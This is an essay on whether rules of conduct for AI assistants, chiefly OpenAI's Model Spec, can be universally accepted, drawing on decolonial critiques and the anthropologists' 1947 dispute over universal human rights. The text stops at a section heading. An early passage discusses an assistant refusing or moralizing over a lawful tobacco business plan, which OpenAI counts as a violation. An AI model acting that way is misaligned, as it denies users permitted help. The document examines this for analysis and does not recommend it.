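# Can Any Rules of Conduct for AI Assistants Claim Universal Acceptance?

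## What assistant norms are and what "universal" could mean

An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. An assistant norm is a rule about how an assistant should behave toward users and third parties, such as "Do not deceive the user." Norms cover when to tell the truth, what to refuse, when to give advice and when to stay neutral. The companies that build assistants write these norms, and a few of them, mostly American or Chinese, do so for users in almost every country. Critics say the norms merely export their developers' values to the rest of the world (the export claim). People who defend a norm often answer that it is universal, but "universal" can mean several things, and evidence that a norm is universal in one sense is often no evidence that it is universal in another.

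Suppose a user asks an assistant to help write a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI discusses this request in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). It approves of an answer that simply supplies the plan and considers it a violation to first press the user to justify the venture ethically. Supplying the plan passes no judgment on tobacco, but it assumes that someone who assists with a lawful project need not first ask what the project will do to other people. A lung specialist might reject that assumption, and an assistant that opened with ethical questions or refused outright would be acting on the specialist's view. Any response the assistant gives therefore favors somebody's idea of what a helper owes to strangers.

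A rule that assistants give balanced answers still depends on moral judgment. In the October 2025 version of its rules, OpenAI (2025) told its models to lay out laws, social norms and cultural perspectives when a user asks whether euthanasia should be legal, and to take no stance. If the user asks whether slavery should be legal, the model should state clearly that it is wrong. Deciding which questions to treat like euthanasia and which to treat like slavery is a moral decision. Silence does not avoid the problem either, because refusing to discuss a polarizing topic, OpenAI wrote, "is itself a form of agenda".

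### How a norm gets into an assistant

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. The first version appeared in 2024 and the current one on October 29, 2026. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company rebuilt the document around faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI also added guidance on following social norms. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new text with the old and finds them philosophically and practically similar. The 2025 version therefore remains a fair guide to the current structure, though not to every rule.

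OpenAI drafts the text internally. Anyone at the company can propose changes, dozens of employees have contributed text, and a group drawn from several departments approves the result. The company also takes in public feedback, some of it through organized studies.

A written norm has no effect until developers train the model to follow it. Developers first train a model to predict text from enormous collections of writing, and it picks up some of the outlooks in that writing. Most then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks, and then adjusts the assistant to produce more answers that the reward model scores highly. In a variant, an AI system compares the answers by following a list of written principles. Human ratings usually reflect written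 rules too, because the company tells the raters what to look for. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, raters considered whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless, and OpenAI reduced their judgments to a single score.

That example comes from *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026), which argues that the method has two weaknesses. A comparison records neither the rater's reasons nor the strength of the preference, and averaging then hides any conflicts. The raters are often crowdworkers, technology workers and university students from WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) populations, which supply most psychological data.

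Training can also fail to make a model follow its written norms. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. Training may lag behind a new version, teach something unintended, or fail to cover unusual situations. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. So a norm might be acceptable everywhere on paper while the assistant's actual conduct leans toward one culture, or the reverse.

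### Fixed limits and defaults

OpenAI gives every rule in the Model Spec a level of authority. The rules at the top are fixed limits that neither users nor the businesses that deploy the model can switch off. For example, the model must refuse to help a user make a bomb. OpenAI says it keeps these limits few and that most of them are prohibitions.

Everything else is a default, which the assistant follows unless the user or the business deploying it asks for something different. A hint is enough to override some defaults. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing. Other defaults, including truthfulness and objectivity, can be overridden only by an explicit instruction, though some readers may expect honesty to be a fixed limit.

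The export claim applies differently to the two kinds of rule. A fixed limit binds a user in Lahore whether or not they agree with it. A default binds them only until they ask for something else, but it also governs every conversation in which nobody asks. OpenAI does not vary its more important defaults by place. It promises that localization in its own consumer products will never override a rule above the level of a guideline, except to comply with the law. Mowshowitz found these commitments unchanged in the 2026 text. The user in Lahore can tell ChatGPT to drop its neutrality on a moral question, but OpenAI will not set a different default for Pakistan.

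### The export claim

The export claim combines three complaints: that the norms come from the developers, that their content suits only some cultures, and that they govern people who had no say in them. Any one of these complaints can apply to a norm without the others.

*Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) was written more than two years before ChatGPT appeared and is about AI in general. It uses the word "metropole", the center of a colonial empire, for the governments and corporations that hold technological power, and argues that they are "empowered to impose normative values and standards". Part of its evidence is a review of AI ethics guidelines that found Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia underrepresented in the debate. It also cites the 2019 G20 summit, where India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign a declaration on data flows, the Osaka Track,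 because they felt it did not reflect their concerns. This is good evidence about who takes part in setting standards, but it does not show that the people who were absent would have written different rules for an assistant.

*Decolonial AI Alignment* (Varshney, 2023) applies the argument to AI assistants. Varshney, a researcher at IBM, argues that developers practice moral absolutism by treating their own Western ethics as correct for everyone and leaving no room for notions of right and wrong that depend on context.

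- Most leading assistants are closed, meaning that outsiders can use them but cannot retrain them. A community has to live with the values that the provider put in. Varshney contrasts this with UlizaLlama, a model for East Africa that the organization Jacaranda Health made by training Meta's open Llama 2 further on Kiswahili text.
- The companies that supply raters make them apply the developer's values instead of their own, and may withhold payment if they do not.
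- Words such as "helpful", "harmless" and "honest" are too general to reject and too general to guide anyone. Varshney's retort is "Helpful to whom?"
- Training starts from explicit instructions. Many societies have taught morality through stories, masks, dance or sculpture, and such teaching has no obvious way in.

Varshney discloses that his employer, IBM, belongs to an alliance of companies that favors open models, so the first of these reasons suits IBM's commercial position, though that doesn't refute it. The reason is dated, however, because developers now let users and businesses change most rules. Varshney replies that such customization stays within the company's own moral frame. This is persuasive about fixed limits, but less so about defaults that a user can reverse in a sentence.

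OpenAI concedes the part of the export claim about where the norms come from. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company said it writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them, while developers and users direct the work inside those boundaries.

But every norm began somewhere, so a local origin does not show that a norm is invalid. Varshney himself recommends a framework from Hindu moral philosophy as a starting point for AI development. In that tradition *dharma*, or right conduct, has a common part, which includes not harming living beings and telling the truth, and a particular part, which depends on a person's role and situation. If this framework's Indian origin is no objection to using it in Kenya or Norway, then a rule against deception can't be rejected in India just because it came from California.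 To show that a norm is wrong for some group, a critic has to point to something in its content or effects.

The scheme also weakens the complaint about fit, at least for the broadest norms. Varshney accepts that truthfulness and non-harm belong to common dharma, and that developers' existing lists of harms already cover several of the common norms. His objection concerns more specific norms, such as those that let a soldier kill or a doctor lie to spare a patient a shock. Fit therefore has to be established norm by norm, and the result is unlikely to be the same for a rule against helping poisoners and a rule about how to discuss arranged marriage.

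The complaint about imposition still applies. A stranger who rewrites the rules of someone else's household has done something objectionable even if the new rules are better. Varshney quotes the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who similarly argues that building AI on a single moral doctrine would impose it on people who do not agree with it. OpenAI has made some effort to consult the public. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) describes pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed the company's rules and its models' behavior, though OpenAI admitted that these studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives. With the 2026 version, it asked the public where they disagreed with the balance it had struck. Such consultation gives people a voice, but OpenAI still decides what the rules are.

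Letting "the community" decide is also difficult, because somebody then has to speak for it. Mohamed and colleagues warn against reducing the world to "West and the rest". A local majority can impose its values as thoroughly as a foreign company can. Varshney notes that Hindu nationalists have borrowed the language of decolonization to justify hostility toward Muslims.

### Why disagreement does not settle the matter

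The fact that moral beliefs differ does not entail that no morality is truer than another, and that second claim does not entail that we should leave other people's morality alone. People arguing about exported values often treat each claim as if it followed from the one before.

Descriptive relativism is the factual thesis that moral beliefs differ deeply between societies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) includes in the thesis that these disagreements matter far more than any agreements. Wong's *Descriptive relativism* (1998) presents the objection that two societies may hold the same fundamental values but apply them under different conditions. It also gives a relativist's reply that different conditions cannot explain disputes over eating animals, the moral status of the fetus, or whether to sacrifice one innocent person for the sake of a hundred.

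Moral relativism, by contrast, holds that moral claims are true or justified only relative to a society or standpoint. The American Anthropological Association took roughly this position in 1947, during the United Nations debate on human rights. Moral disagreement alone does not establish relativism. People once disagreed about what causes malaria, but that does not mean the cause varied between societies. The relativist also needs the premise that reasoning and evidence could not settle fundamental moral disputes even in principle. That premise may be true, but a catalog of differing customs does not establish it. Some definitions obscure this by including the premise in descriptive relativism itself. For instance, *Cultural and Moral Relativism*, in the Encyclopedia of Evolutionary Psychological Science, limits descriptive relativism to "irresolvable" disagreements.

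Moral relativism also does not imply a duty to tolerate other values. Suppose relativism is true and a society's standards require its members to spread their values abroad. Spreading them is then right relative to those standards, and the relativist has no neutral standard by which to call it wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers reject the popular inference from relativism to tolerance. A person can also believe in objective moral truth and think it wrong to force that truth on others.

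Critics of AI companies therefore have little reason to rely on relativism. When Varshney objects to imposition, he means the objection to bind a company in San Francisco whatever its employees believe, and a thoroughgoing relativist could not guarantee that it does.

### Four tests and two checks

"Universal" can mean at least four things, and a norm may pass one of the corresponding tests while failing another.

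A norm is *attested* if it appears in anthropologists' descriptions of every society sampled. Such a norm is not peculiar to the West. But these descriptions mostly concern what people owed to one another, often to kin and neighbors, and none of the people described dealt with a machine that could talk. A practice can also be widespread and wrong, as slavery was.

A norm is *endorsed* if most people in each population surveyed support it. Researchers can test this by asking living people directly about assistants, but the results depend on who is sampled. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale used answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries, an unusually wide spread for this kind of research, but every respondent was an English-speaking crowdworker. A majority can also support a norm that treats a minority badly.

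A norm is *agreed* if governments or other representative bodies from all regions have adopted it. Of the four tests, this one most directly addresses whether a norm is imposed, because adoption is a form of consent. The Osaka Track failed this test when three large countries stayed out. But some governments represent very few of their citizens, and diplomats often reach agreement by choosing words that each side can read in its own way.

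Finally, a norm is *justifiable* if people from different moral traditions can each accept it for their own reasons. Philosophers following John Rawls call such agreement an overlapping consensus. A Hindu might refuse to deceive because truthfulness is part of dharma, a follower of Kant because a lie uses the listener as a tool, and a shopkeeper because cheated customers do not come back. A norm that passes this test does not depend on Western premises. This is also the easiest test to pass in theory, since a philosopher can construct reasons on behalf of people who have never accepted them.

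These tests can show how far a norm reaches beyond its makers, which is the point at issue in the export claim, but they cannot prove the norm correct. In 1700, a norm condemning all slavery would have failed the attested and agreed tests, but it would still have been right.

A vague enough norm can pass almost any test, so two further checks apply to every candidate. One is whether the norm keeps its meaning when someone makes it specific. In Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's analysis, truthfulness was by far the most popular request. 49 percent of respondents asked for it, while most other values were each requested by fewer than a quarter. The rest did not necessarily oppose truthfulness, since respondents wrote only a few sentences each about whatever came to mind. But some of those who wanted truthfulness meant claims with sources, some meant the opinions of experts, and some wanted unpopular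 views included. An assistant that defers to experts will disappoint a user who wanted unpopular views. OpenAI makes a similar point about its own document, calling "Be honest" a good value but "not a complete decision procedure".

The other check is whether the norm holds when it conflicts with another value. Few people would object to any of the Model Spec's five values, as Mowshowitz observes, but the values often conflict. OpenAI instructs its models to be both warm and honest, and when these conflict it allows politeness but rules out white lies that amount to flattery and work against the user's interest. The doctor in Varshney's example tells a far more serious lie for the patient's own good, and particular dharma permits it. A survey asking whether honesty matters would find agreement between the two traditions, but they might still disagree about what an assistant should tell a frightened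 patient who asks what a scan result means.

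## The anthropologists' dispute over universal human rights

In 1947, while the United Nations was drafting a list of rights for everyone, an American anthropologist warned that the drafters were about to mistake Western values for universal ones. Critics of AI companies now make much the same complaint. The human rights debate has had almost eighty years to develop, and governments from every region have since voted on the resulting list.

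The American Anthropological Association's *Statement on Human Rights* is dated June 24, 1947, almost eighteen months before the UN adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Its author, Melville Herskovits, studied African and African American cultures. He was commenting on a plan for the declaration, since nobody had yet written the final text.

### Herskovits's argument

Herskovits asked how a declaration could apply to all human beings without merely stating the values of Western Europe and America. He began with factual claims. People absorb their group's customs from birth, and those customs shape their behavior, hopes and values. Every people finds ways to feed itself, live together and govern itself, but no two do so in exactly the same way. Because everyone learns one way of life first, nearly everyone thinks their own is best.

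He then turned to colonial history. He thought that most peoples are willing to live and let live, but that Western Europe and America treated cultural difference as "a summons to action" because they had expanding economies, control of armaments and an evangelical religion. They exploited other peoples, took away their self-government and told them that their beliefs were superstition. This account mixes fact with moral judgment. The conquests are well documented, but his claim that most other peoples were tolerant is doubtful, since the Mongols and the Aztecs also built empires by force.

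Herskovits drew three propositions from all this:

- Individuals develop their personalities through their culture, so respect for individuals requires respect for cultures.
- Science has found no technique for ranking cultures by quality, and this fact supports respect for their differences.
- Standards and values are relative to the culture they come from, so a declaration that grows out of one culture's moral code will apply less well to mankind as a whole.

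The reasoning behind all three claims is shaky. A girl may develop through her culture and still suffer under one of its rules, so respecting her may mean criticizing the rule. If no method can rank cultures, science supports neither contempt nor respect for other people's customs. The point about ranking was still useful in 1947, because it removed the excuse that science had shown colonized peoples to be inferior. Herskovits strengthened it by noting that any normal person can learn any part of any culture. The claim about relative standards is shaky because people can accept a value that came from another culture, so an Indonesian might hold a value that Thomas Jefferson also held.

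Herskovits concluded that the declaration should begin with a right of people to live by their own traditions, and that worldwide standards should start from the idea that "man is free only when he lives as his society defines freedom". For colonized peoples in 1947, this was a demand for self-rule.

Some passages fit poorly with Herskovits's later reputation as a relativist. He complained that Westerners had overlooked "the hard core of similarities between cultures". He also cited the worldwide enthusiasm for the Atlantic Charter, the 1941 Anglo-American statement of war aims, as evidence that very different peoples understand and want freedom. Englund (2016), in *Human rights*, uses such passages to argue that Herskovits was really writing about unequal power. Herskovits pointed out, for instance, that slave owners wrote the American Bill of Rights, and he doubted that people who had lived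 under colonial rule would trust their rulers' professions of freedom.

Englund is right about the history, but the claim that standards are relative to culture is plainly relativist. The text's argument about colonial power doesn't depend on its argument about relativism. Someone who believes that certain values hold everywhere can condemn colonial rule at least as firmly as Herskovits did.

### Whose statement it was

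The Statement's heading names the Association's Executive Board as its author. But according to the American Anthropological Association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* (2020), Herskovits wrote the earlier Statement in a personal capacity, and people only later took it for something like an official position.

A letter found by the anthropologist Mark Goodale explains much of the confusion. In 1947 UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, was running its own survey on human rights, and Herskovits answered it. Goodale reports in *Letters to the Contrary* (2018) that Herskovits then wrote to the Association's president, Clyde Kluckhohn, enclosing the draft he had sent to UNESCO and saying he had revised it so that it could go to the UN Commission on Human Rights "from the Association". So he had written first for himself and then for the Association. Global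 Challenges' *Human Rights and Anthropology* leaves out the UNESCO stage and describes members of the UN's drafting committee approaching the Association for its views.

Englund notes that the Association's members never voted on the Statement. It is therefore good evidence of what Herskovits thought, but not of what anthropologists in general thought. This leaves the Statement open to its own objection to a few people speaking for everyone.

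### Steward, Barnett and the problem of Nazi Germany

Two colleagues objected within a year. In *Comments on the Statement on Human Rights* (1948), Julian Steward accepted that nobody could oppose treating colonized peoples with understanding. But he argued that a universal principle had to cover powerful countries too, and he doubted that anthropologists meant to approve of India's caste system, the "racial caste system of the United States" or Western economic imperialism.

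Nazi Germany was the hardest case. Young Germans had developed their personalities through a Nazi youth movement, and Herskovits plainly did not want the world to respect that. He had allowed an exception where a state denies its citizens a voice or conquers its neighbors. Others may then appeal to the people's "underlying cultural values" to restrain it. Steward called this "the fatal breach in the dyke". Anthropologists who separate a culture's deeper values from its current politics, and side with the deeper values, are judging the culture, and Herskovits had said that science gave them no means of doing so. Steward also thought the separation unrealistic, since anthropologists taught that the parts of a culture are interconnected.

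H. G. Barnett's comment, *On Science and Human Rights* (1948), raised a related worry about giving moral and political advice the authority of science.

Herskovits's solution is better than Steward allowed. Some Germans opposed Hitler for Christian, socialist or liberal reasons that were as German as Hitler's. A culture with rival values can produce its own critics, and outsiders can support them without bringing in foreign values. But such a society has no single definition of freedom, so anyone who defends Herskovits this way has to give up the principle that people are free only as their society defines freedom.

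Brown (2008), in *Cultural Relativism 2.0*, reports that relativists of Herskovits's generation criticized Western institutions while sparing others, and that Herskovits justified this by the West's far greater capacity to impose its ways. That is a sensible reason to watch the strong more closely, but it doesn't justify exempting the caste system from criticism, since its victims also live under a power they did not choose.

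### People who disagree with their own culture

In May 1947, a month before Herskovits finished the Statement, the Indian political scientist S. V. Puntambekar sent his own answer to UNESCO. Extracts appear in The UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* (2018). Puntambekar shared Herskovits's opposition to colonial rule. He wanted the British out of India and called foreign rule "a damnable thing". But he also wanted people to be free from any state, community or church that forced them into a prescribed way of life. He complained that the world no longer contained human beings, "but only religious men, racial men, caste men or group men". A right to live as one's society defines freedom would have left Puntambekar subject to the groups he wanted to escape.

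Feminist anthropologists made the same argument with more evidence. Brown credits them with much of the profession's later move toward human rights, and singles out Gayle Rubin's essay *The Traffic in Women* (1975). Herskovits's generation had tended to describe a society as a moral whole, but the feminists described men and women as having opposed interests, and fighting over them, even in small tribal societies. So when an official or an elder says "our culture accepts this", it is fair to ask which members accept it and what happens to those who refuse.

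The existence of dissenters shows only that outsiders cannot assume everyone living under a custom supports it. A dissenter may be wrong or speak for very few people, and outsiders tend to notice the dissenters who already agree with them. Brown cites Lila Abu-Lughod's 2002 essay on Muslim women as a warning against simple moralizing in the name of rights.

### Does a universal demand for tolerance contradict itself?

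Philosophers have often accused Herskovits of contradicting himself. They argue that if all standards are local, then so is the standard that everyone should tolerate other cultures, and he had no grounds for urging it on the whole world.

The best-known reply is Clifford Geertz's *Anti Anti-Relativism* (1984). Geertz, the most widely read American anthropologist of his day, attacked the fear of relativism without defending relativism itself, which he called "a drained term". He compared himself to Americans who had opposed the obsession with communism during the Cold War but had no affection for the Soviet Union. One critic had written that relativism leaves no room for criticism, and the historian Paul Johnson had traced both world wars and the Holocaust to a "relativist heresy". Geertz thought the danger largely imaginary and provincialism the more realistic worry. He knew of hardly anyone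 who had lost all sense of right and wrong by reading about other cultures, but he knew many people who had never questioned the assumptions of their own.

Geertz denied that Herskovits's passionate call for tolerance was a simple contradiction. He wrote that it expressed a perception that in such a varied world "rushing to judgment is more than a mistake, it's a crime". This reading removes the contradiction, but only by changing Herskovits's claim. A ban on hasty judgment is itself a moral rule that Geertz applies to everyone, and people who obey it can still conclude, after long study, that a custom is cruel.

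Brown proposes something similar, a relativism that serves as a rule of thumb and keeps anthropologists alert to views that challenge their own. This version is hard to object to, and it's good advice for anyone drafting rules for strangers, though it doesn't determine what those rules should be.

### How the Declaration came about

Eleanor Roosevelt chaired the eighteen-member Commission on Human Rights. John Humphrey, a Canadian lawyer on the UN staff, wrote the first draft. A committee of the General Assembly later discussed the Commission's text at 85 meetings, according to Humphrey's account in Equitas' *Happy 75th Birthday Universal Declaration of Human Rights* (2024).

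Delegates from outside the West changed the Declaration's text. Roth, in *P.C. Chang and Charles Malik*, credits Chang, the Chinese delegate, with the document's religious neutrality, with the references to duties in Articles 1 and 29, and with the case for including human dignity in the Preamble. Malik, from Lebanon, stressed the individual. Hansa Mehta of India objected to the phrase "all men" in Article 1, which became "all human beings". These contributions show that the Declaration was not purely a Western product, though Chang and Malik had both studied in the United States. They are weaker evidence of what ordinary people in the delegates' countries would have thought of it.

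The General Assembly adopted the Declaration on December 10, 1948. The encyclopedia entry *Human Rights* records 48 votes in favor, none against, six abstentions and two members absent, which leaves two of the UN's 58 members at the time unaccounted for. The usual count is eight abstentions: the Soviet Union, Ukraine, Byelorussia, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Yugoslavia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Their reasons varied. South Africa was building apartheid, and the communist states thought the text too weak on economic rights and on the role of the state. Only Saudi Arabia made the kind of objection that Herskovits had predicted. Brown, drawing on the legal scholar Mary Ann Glendon, reports that the Saudi delegation called the freedoms to marry and to change one's religion Western ideas, and that few other delegations agreed.

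Herskovits had warned that a declaration in the old style would not convince "the Indonesian, the African, the Indian, the Chinese". India and China voted for the Declaration. Indonesia was not yet a UN member, and neither was most of Africa, which European powers still ruled. The Declaration won agreement among the states that existed, but many of the people with most reason to distrust it had no vote.

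Englund thinks later events proved Herskovits right, because new political and military elites in Asia and Africa refused to accept the Declaration as their own. But their refusal is weak evidence of what the people they governed thought, because human rights restrain those in power.

The dispute resumed in 1993, when the UN held a world conference on human rights in Vienna. Asian governments met beforehand in Bangkok. They accepted that human rights are universal in nature, but wanted states to take account of "national and regional particularities" and differences in history, culture and religion when applying them. They also opposed making development aid depend on a country's human rights record. Asian non-governmental organizations, which had met in Bangkok just before the governments did, rejected culture as an excuse for violating rights, especially those of women. This was the argument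 from dissent again, made this time by people from the region whose values the governments claimed to represent.

In Vienna, 171 states adopted a declaration by consensus. The agreement was far broader than that of 1948, because most former colonies took part. The declaration describes the universality of human rights as beyond question. One sentence keeps the Bangkok phrase about particularities but adds that every state must protect all human rights whatever its political, economic or cultural system, so each side could quote the half that supported its position.

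### The UNESCO survey

UNESCO tried to show that the world's traditions already agreed on human rights. In March and April 1947 it sent between 150 and 170 questionnaires to thinkers and institutions and received around sixty replies, as Goodale recounts in the UNESCO Courier. A committee of experts wrote a report for the Commission on Human Rights. Most of the Commission's members had apparently never heard of the project. In December 1947 the Commission voted 8 to 4, with one abstention, not to distribute the report to member states or use it in the drafting.

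Historians rediscovered the survey in the 1990s, and some took it as proof that every culture contains the principles of human rights. Goodale searched the archives and found very little evidence for this. By Goodale's count, only 12 percent of the essays clearly supported the form and structure of what became the Declaration, and all of these were by Americans except one by a Brazilian. Only one of the survey's respondents was a woman. Three members of UNESCO's committee had submitted essays critical of human rights. The committee's report largely followed the views of Richard McKeon, the American philosopher who drafted it.

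However, most of the opposition in the survey came from within the West, and the survey does not show that people outside the West rejected rights. Communist, socialist and social democratic replies made up one of the two largest groups. In UNESCO's *Human Rights*, the 1949 volume of replies, John Lewis called absolute and inherent rights a myth and proposed basing rights on human needs instead. Herskovits had contrasted the values of "the West" with those of other cultures, but Western intellectuals of 1947 disagreed among themselves about whether a declaration of rights was worth having.

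Goodale also discounts the few Asian replies. He thinks Puntambekar and the Muslim poet and politician Humayun Kabir were mainly showing that a Hindu or a Muslim could support the ordinary liberal idea of rights. That seems too harsh on Puntambekar, at least. He set out ten freedoms and virtues that he attributed to Manu, the lawgiver of Hindu tradition, and the Buddha. Five are things society owes each person: freedom from violence, want, exploitation, dishonor, and early death and disease. The other five are qualities each person needs, such as compassion and freedom from fear. He argued that freedoms without matching virtues would lead to chaos, which is a real departure from the liberal model.

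The Chinese philosopher Lo Chung-Shu told UNESCO that Chinese had no word for "rights" until the nineteenth century, when translators adopted a term that literally means "power and interest". Yet Chinese thinkers had long held that a people may overthrow a ruler who oppresses them, so someone who searched only for the word would have missed the idea. Someone who found the idea could also read too much into it, because a right to revolt against a tyrant doesn't give anyone a right to criticize a tolerable ruler.

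### Agreement without shared reasons

The philosopher Jacques Maritain, who wrote the introduction to UNESCO's volume, told of a meeting at which someone marveled that people of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. They replied that they agreed about the rights, provided that nobody asked them why. Maritain, a Catholic, believed that natural law supplied the correct reasons, but he didn't think the others had to accept those reasons before they could all act together.

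During the drafting, for example, some delegates wanted Article 1 to trace human dignity to God or to nature, but Chang argued for leaving both out. Believers and atheists could then each supply their own foundation.

John Rawls developed this kind of agreement into the theory of overlapping consensus in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He argued that citizens of a free society will always hold different religious and philosophical doctrines, but that each doctrine can supply its own grounds for the same basic principles of justice. He distinguished this consensus from a truce, in which the parties keep the peace only because neither can win. A party that grows stronger has reason to break a truce, but in an overlapping consensus it still has its own moral reasons to keep the agreement.

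Rawls was writing about citizens who already share a constitutional democracy. When he turned to relations between peoples, in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he defended a much shorter list of human rights than the UN's. Fewer principles are likely to win agreement from a wider range of people.

Charles Taylor applied the idea across civilizations in *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights* (1999). He suggested that societies might agree on norms of conduct while justifying them differently and even giving them different legal forms. He pointed to Buddhist reformers in Thailand who supported democracy and human rights because of the Buddhist commitment to non-violence. But Taylor did not think Maritain's arrangement could last if nobody ever asked why, because people who don't understand each other's reasons will be surprised by how others apply the rule and start to suspect bad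 faith.

The Sudanese legal scholar Abdullahi An-Na'im worked through a case of this kind in 1992. Almost every tradition condemns cruel, inhuman or degrading punishment, yet Islamic law prescribes amputation of the hand for certain thefts. A Muslim who believes that God commanded the penalty, and that suffering it in this life spares the thief a worse one in the next, will not consider it cruel. Outsiders cannot change that believer's mind just by calling it cruel. An-Na'im, himself a Muslim, thought that Muslims could restrict the penalty by arguing from within their own tradition, for instance by insisting on its strict conditions, and that dialogue between cultures could then extend what they agreed on. His approach is slow and may fail, but it takes seriously the fact that people can agree on the wording of a rule and still disagree about what it forbids.

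In 2020 Iason Gabriel, of the AI company DeepMind, applied the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. He argued that developers need fair principles that people can endorse despite their different moral beliefs, and do not need to discover the one true morality. One way to find such principles is through an overlapping consensus, and Gabriel suggested human rights as a possible basis for it. He also discussed two other ways, which were to ask what principles people would choose if they did not know their own position in the world, and to combine people's actual views by voting or similar methods.

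Human rights would help a developer with some rules, such as one against assisting a massacre. But the Universal Declaration mainly addresses what governments might do to their citizens. It doesn't settle whether an assistant should volunteer an opinion about a user's choice of career.

### Finding common principles and carrying them abroad

Herskovits had complained that people overlooked the similarities between cultures, but he never listed any. The political scientist Alison Dundes Renteln took up that task in *International Human Rights* (1990). She held that relativism is a thesis about how people acquire their values and does not oblige anyone to be tolerant. A relativist may criticize another society, so long as she admits where her standard comes from. This version avoids the charge of contradiction and treats the existence of shared principles as a question for research.

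Renteln's main example was retribution in proportion to the offense, which she found in many unrelated societies and took as support for a universal principle against arbitrary killing. This is a large inference, because proportional retribution can coexist with blood feuds, in which a killer's innocent cousin is killed for the crime. People may therefore share the principle and still disagree about whom it protects. Anthropologists have since collected ethnographic evidence on a larger scale, which is needed to judge whether such rules appear everywhere.

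Sally Engle Merry studied what happens after governments have agreed. According to Englund, she followed campaigns against violence toward women in five countries and watched activists introduce the same tools in different places, such as shelters, counseling and training programs. The activists succeeded only where they knew and respected the local culture. Merry called the process "vernacularization", after the word for a place's everyday language. In Fiji, a UN committee objected to *bulubulu*, a ceremony in which an offender's family apologizes to the victim's, because men used it to escape punishment for rape. Merry found that Fijian women's advocates mostly wanted to stop that use, not abolish the ceremony.

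Englund's research in Malawi shows the process failing. Activists there translated human rights into local languages with little consultation, because they assumed that poor people had no moral ideas worth building on. They also emphasized political liberties over food, work and wages. The phrase "human rights" got a bad name among the country's poor majority. Foreign imposition doesn't fully explain the failure, since Malawi's government had accepted these rights and some of the activists were Malawian.

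### The Association changes its position

In June 1999 the members of the American Anthropological Association voted to adopt its *Declaration on Anthropology and Human Rights*. It takes the Universal Declaration as a "base line" and commits the Association to "protest and oppose" when a society denies people the chance to realize their capacity for culture. Herskovits had asked in 1947 for respect for cultures, whereas the 1999 text gives rights to "people and groups", including the right to change their way of life, and so protects dissenters as well as traditions. The right to change applies only "so long as such activities do not diminish the same capacities of others".

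That condition resolves Steward's question about Nazi Germany and the caste system, since both plainly diminish the capacities of others. It is also a universal moral standard, the kind Herskovits thought no single culture could supply. The Association still kept part of Herskovits's complaint. It contrasted its respect for concrete human differences with "the abstract legal uniformity of Western tradition", and wanted to add collective rights and a clean environment to the list of human rights.

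The 2020 statement makes stronger claims for both universality and cultural relativity. It describes human rights as inherent in human existence, so laws recognize rather than create them. It also calls earlier attempts to write them down "culture-bound", and describes their universality as "rooted, at least partly, in their contingency and contextual relativity". These claims are hard to reconcile. Perhaps the Association means that everyone has rights but their exact content is open to negotiation, in which case fairly little about them is universal.

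The American Anthropological Association is clearer on procedure. It wants all interested parties to take part in framing the laws that recognize rights, and says that no jurisdiction should impose its own interpretation on another. Anthropologists kept Herskovits's worry about power but dropped most of his relativism. The 2020 statement also attributes to him the argument that human rights encode Western ideas of private property, though the 1947 text does not mention private property.

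### Lessons for the rules of AI assistants

A critic who says that a rule does not suit Pakistani culture has to answer the argument from dissent, because Pakistanis disagree with one another. The same argument applies to a common proposal for making assistants less Western, which is to fit the defaults to each country. If a developer matched the default to majority opinion in Pakistan, Pakistanis who disagreed would get an assistant that favored the majority's view. A single worldwide default avoids this but favors the developer's view everywhere. Whatever default the developer chooses, dissenters are safest if they can change it themselves.

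Governments voted for the Universal Declaration, but it was not binding law. *The Global Politics of Human Rights* (2023) describes it as a statement of aspirations on which later treaties built. Opponents could therefore fight it again at every stage, in treaty negotiations, parliaments and courts. No outside body voted on OpenAI's Model Spec, yet OpenAI can train a model on a new rule and release it to users around the world at once. On the other hand, a user can switch to a rival assistant more easily than a citizen can move to another country. OpenAI can also correct a bad rule in months, while the Declaration's text has not changed since 1948.

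Consultation cannot take the place of a vote. UNESCO chose whom to ask, let a small committee summarize the answers, and then could not get the Commission to use them. The members of the public who reviewed OpenAI's rules had no more power over the outcome than UNESCO's philosophers did. A consultation gives people real influence only if it can overturn a rule the company wants to keep.

Developers could also learn from Malawi. "Human agency", one of the Model Spec's five values, began as an English phrase. Before relying on it in Chichewa or Urdu, a developer could ask speakers of those languages what the translated rule requires of an assistant, and compare their answers with the intended meaning.

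## The search for moral rules found in every society

Renteln looked for shared principles one at a time, while the anthropologist Donald Brown (not the Brown who wrote about Herskovits) proposed a list. In *Human Universals* (1991), he claimed that every society has moral notions of reciprocity, generosity, empathy, etiquette, hospitality, sexual modesty and property. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse say in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019) that the book gives no data for these claims, which they regard as hypotheses that still need evidence. They drew up seven rules of their own and checked them against descriptions of 60 societies.

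The question is much older than either list. John Locke thought that almost every moral principle was despised by some whole society somewhere. David Hume thought that people in all nations and ages had admired qualities such as justice, courage and fidelity. If Locke was right, any norm a developer chooses must be a local custom, and the export claim is hard to refute.

### Seven rules from the theory of games

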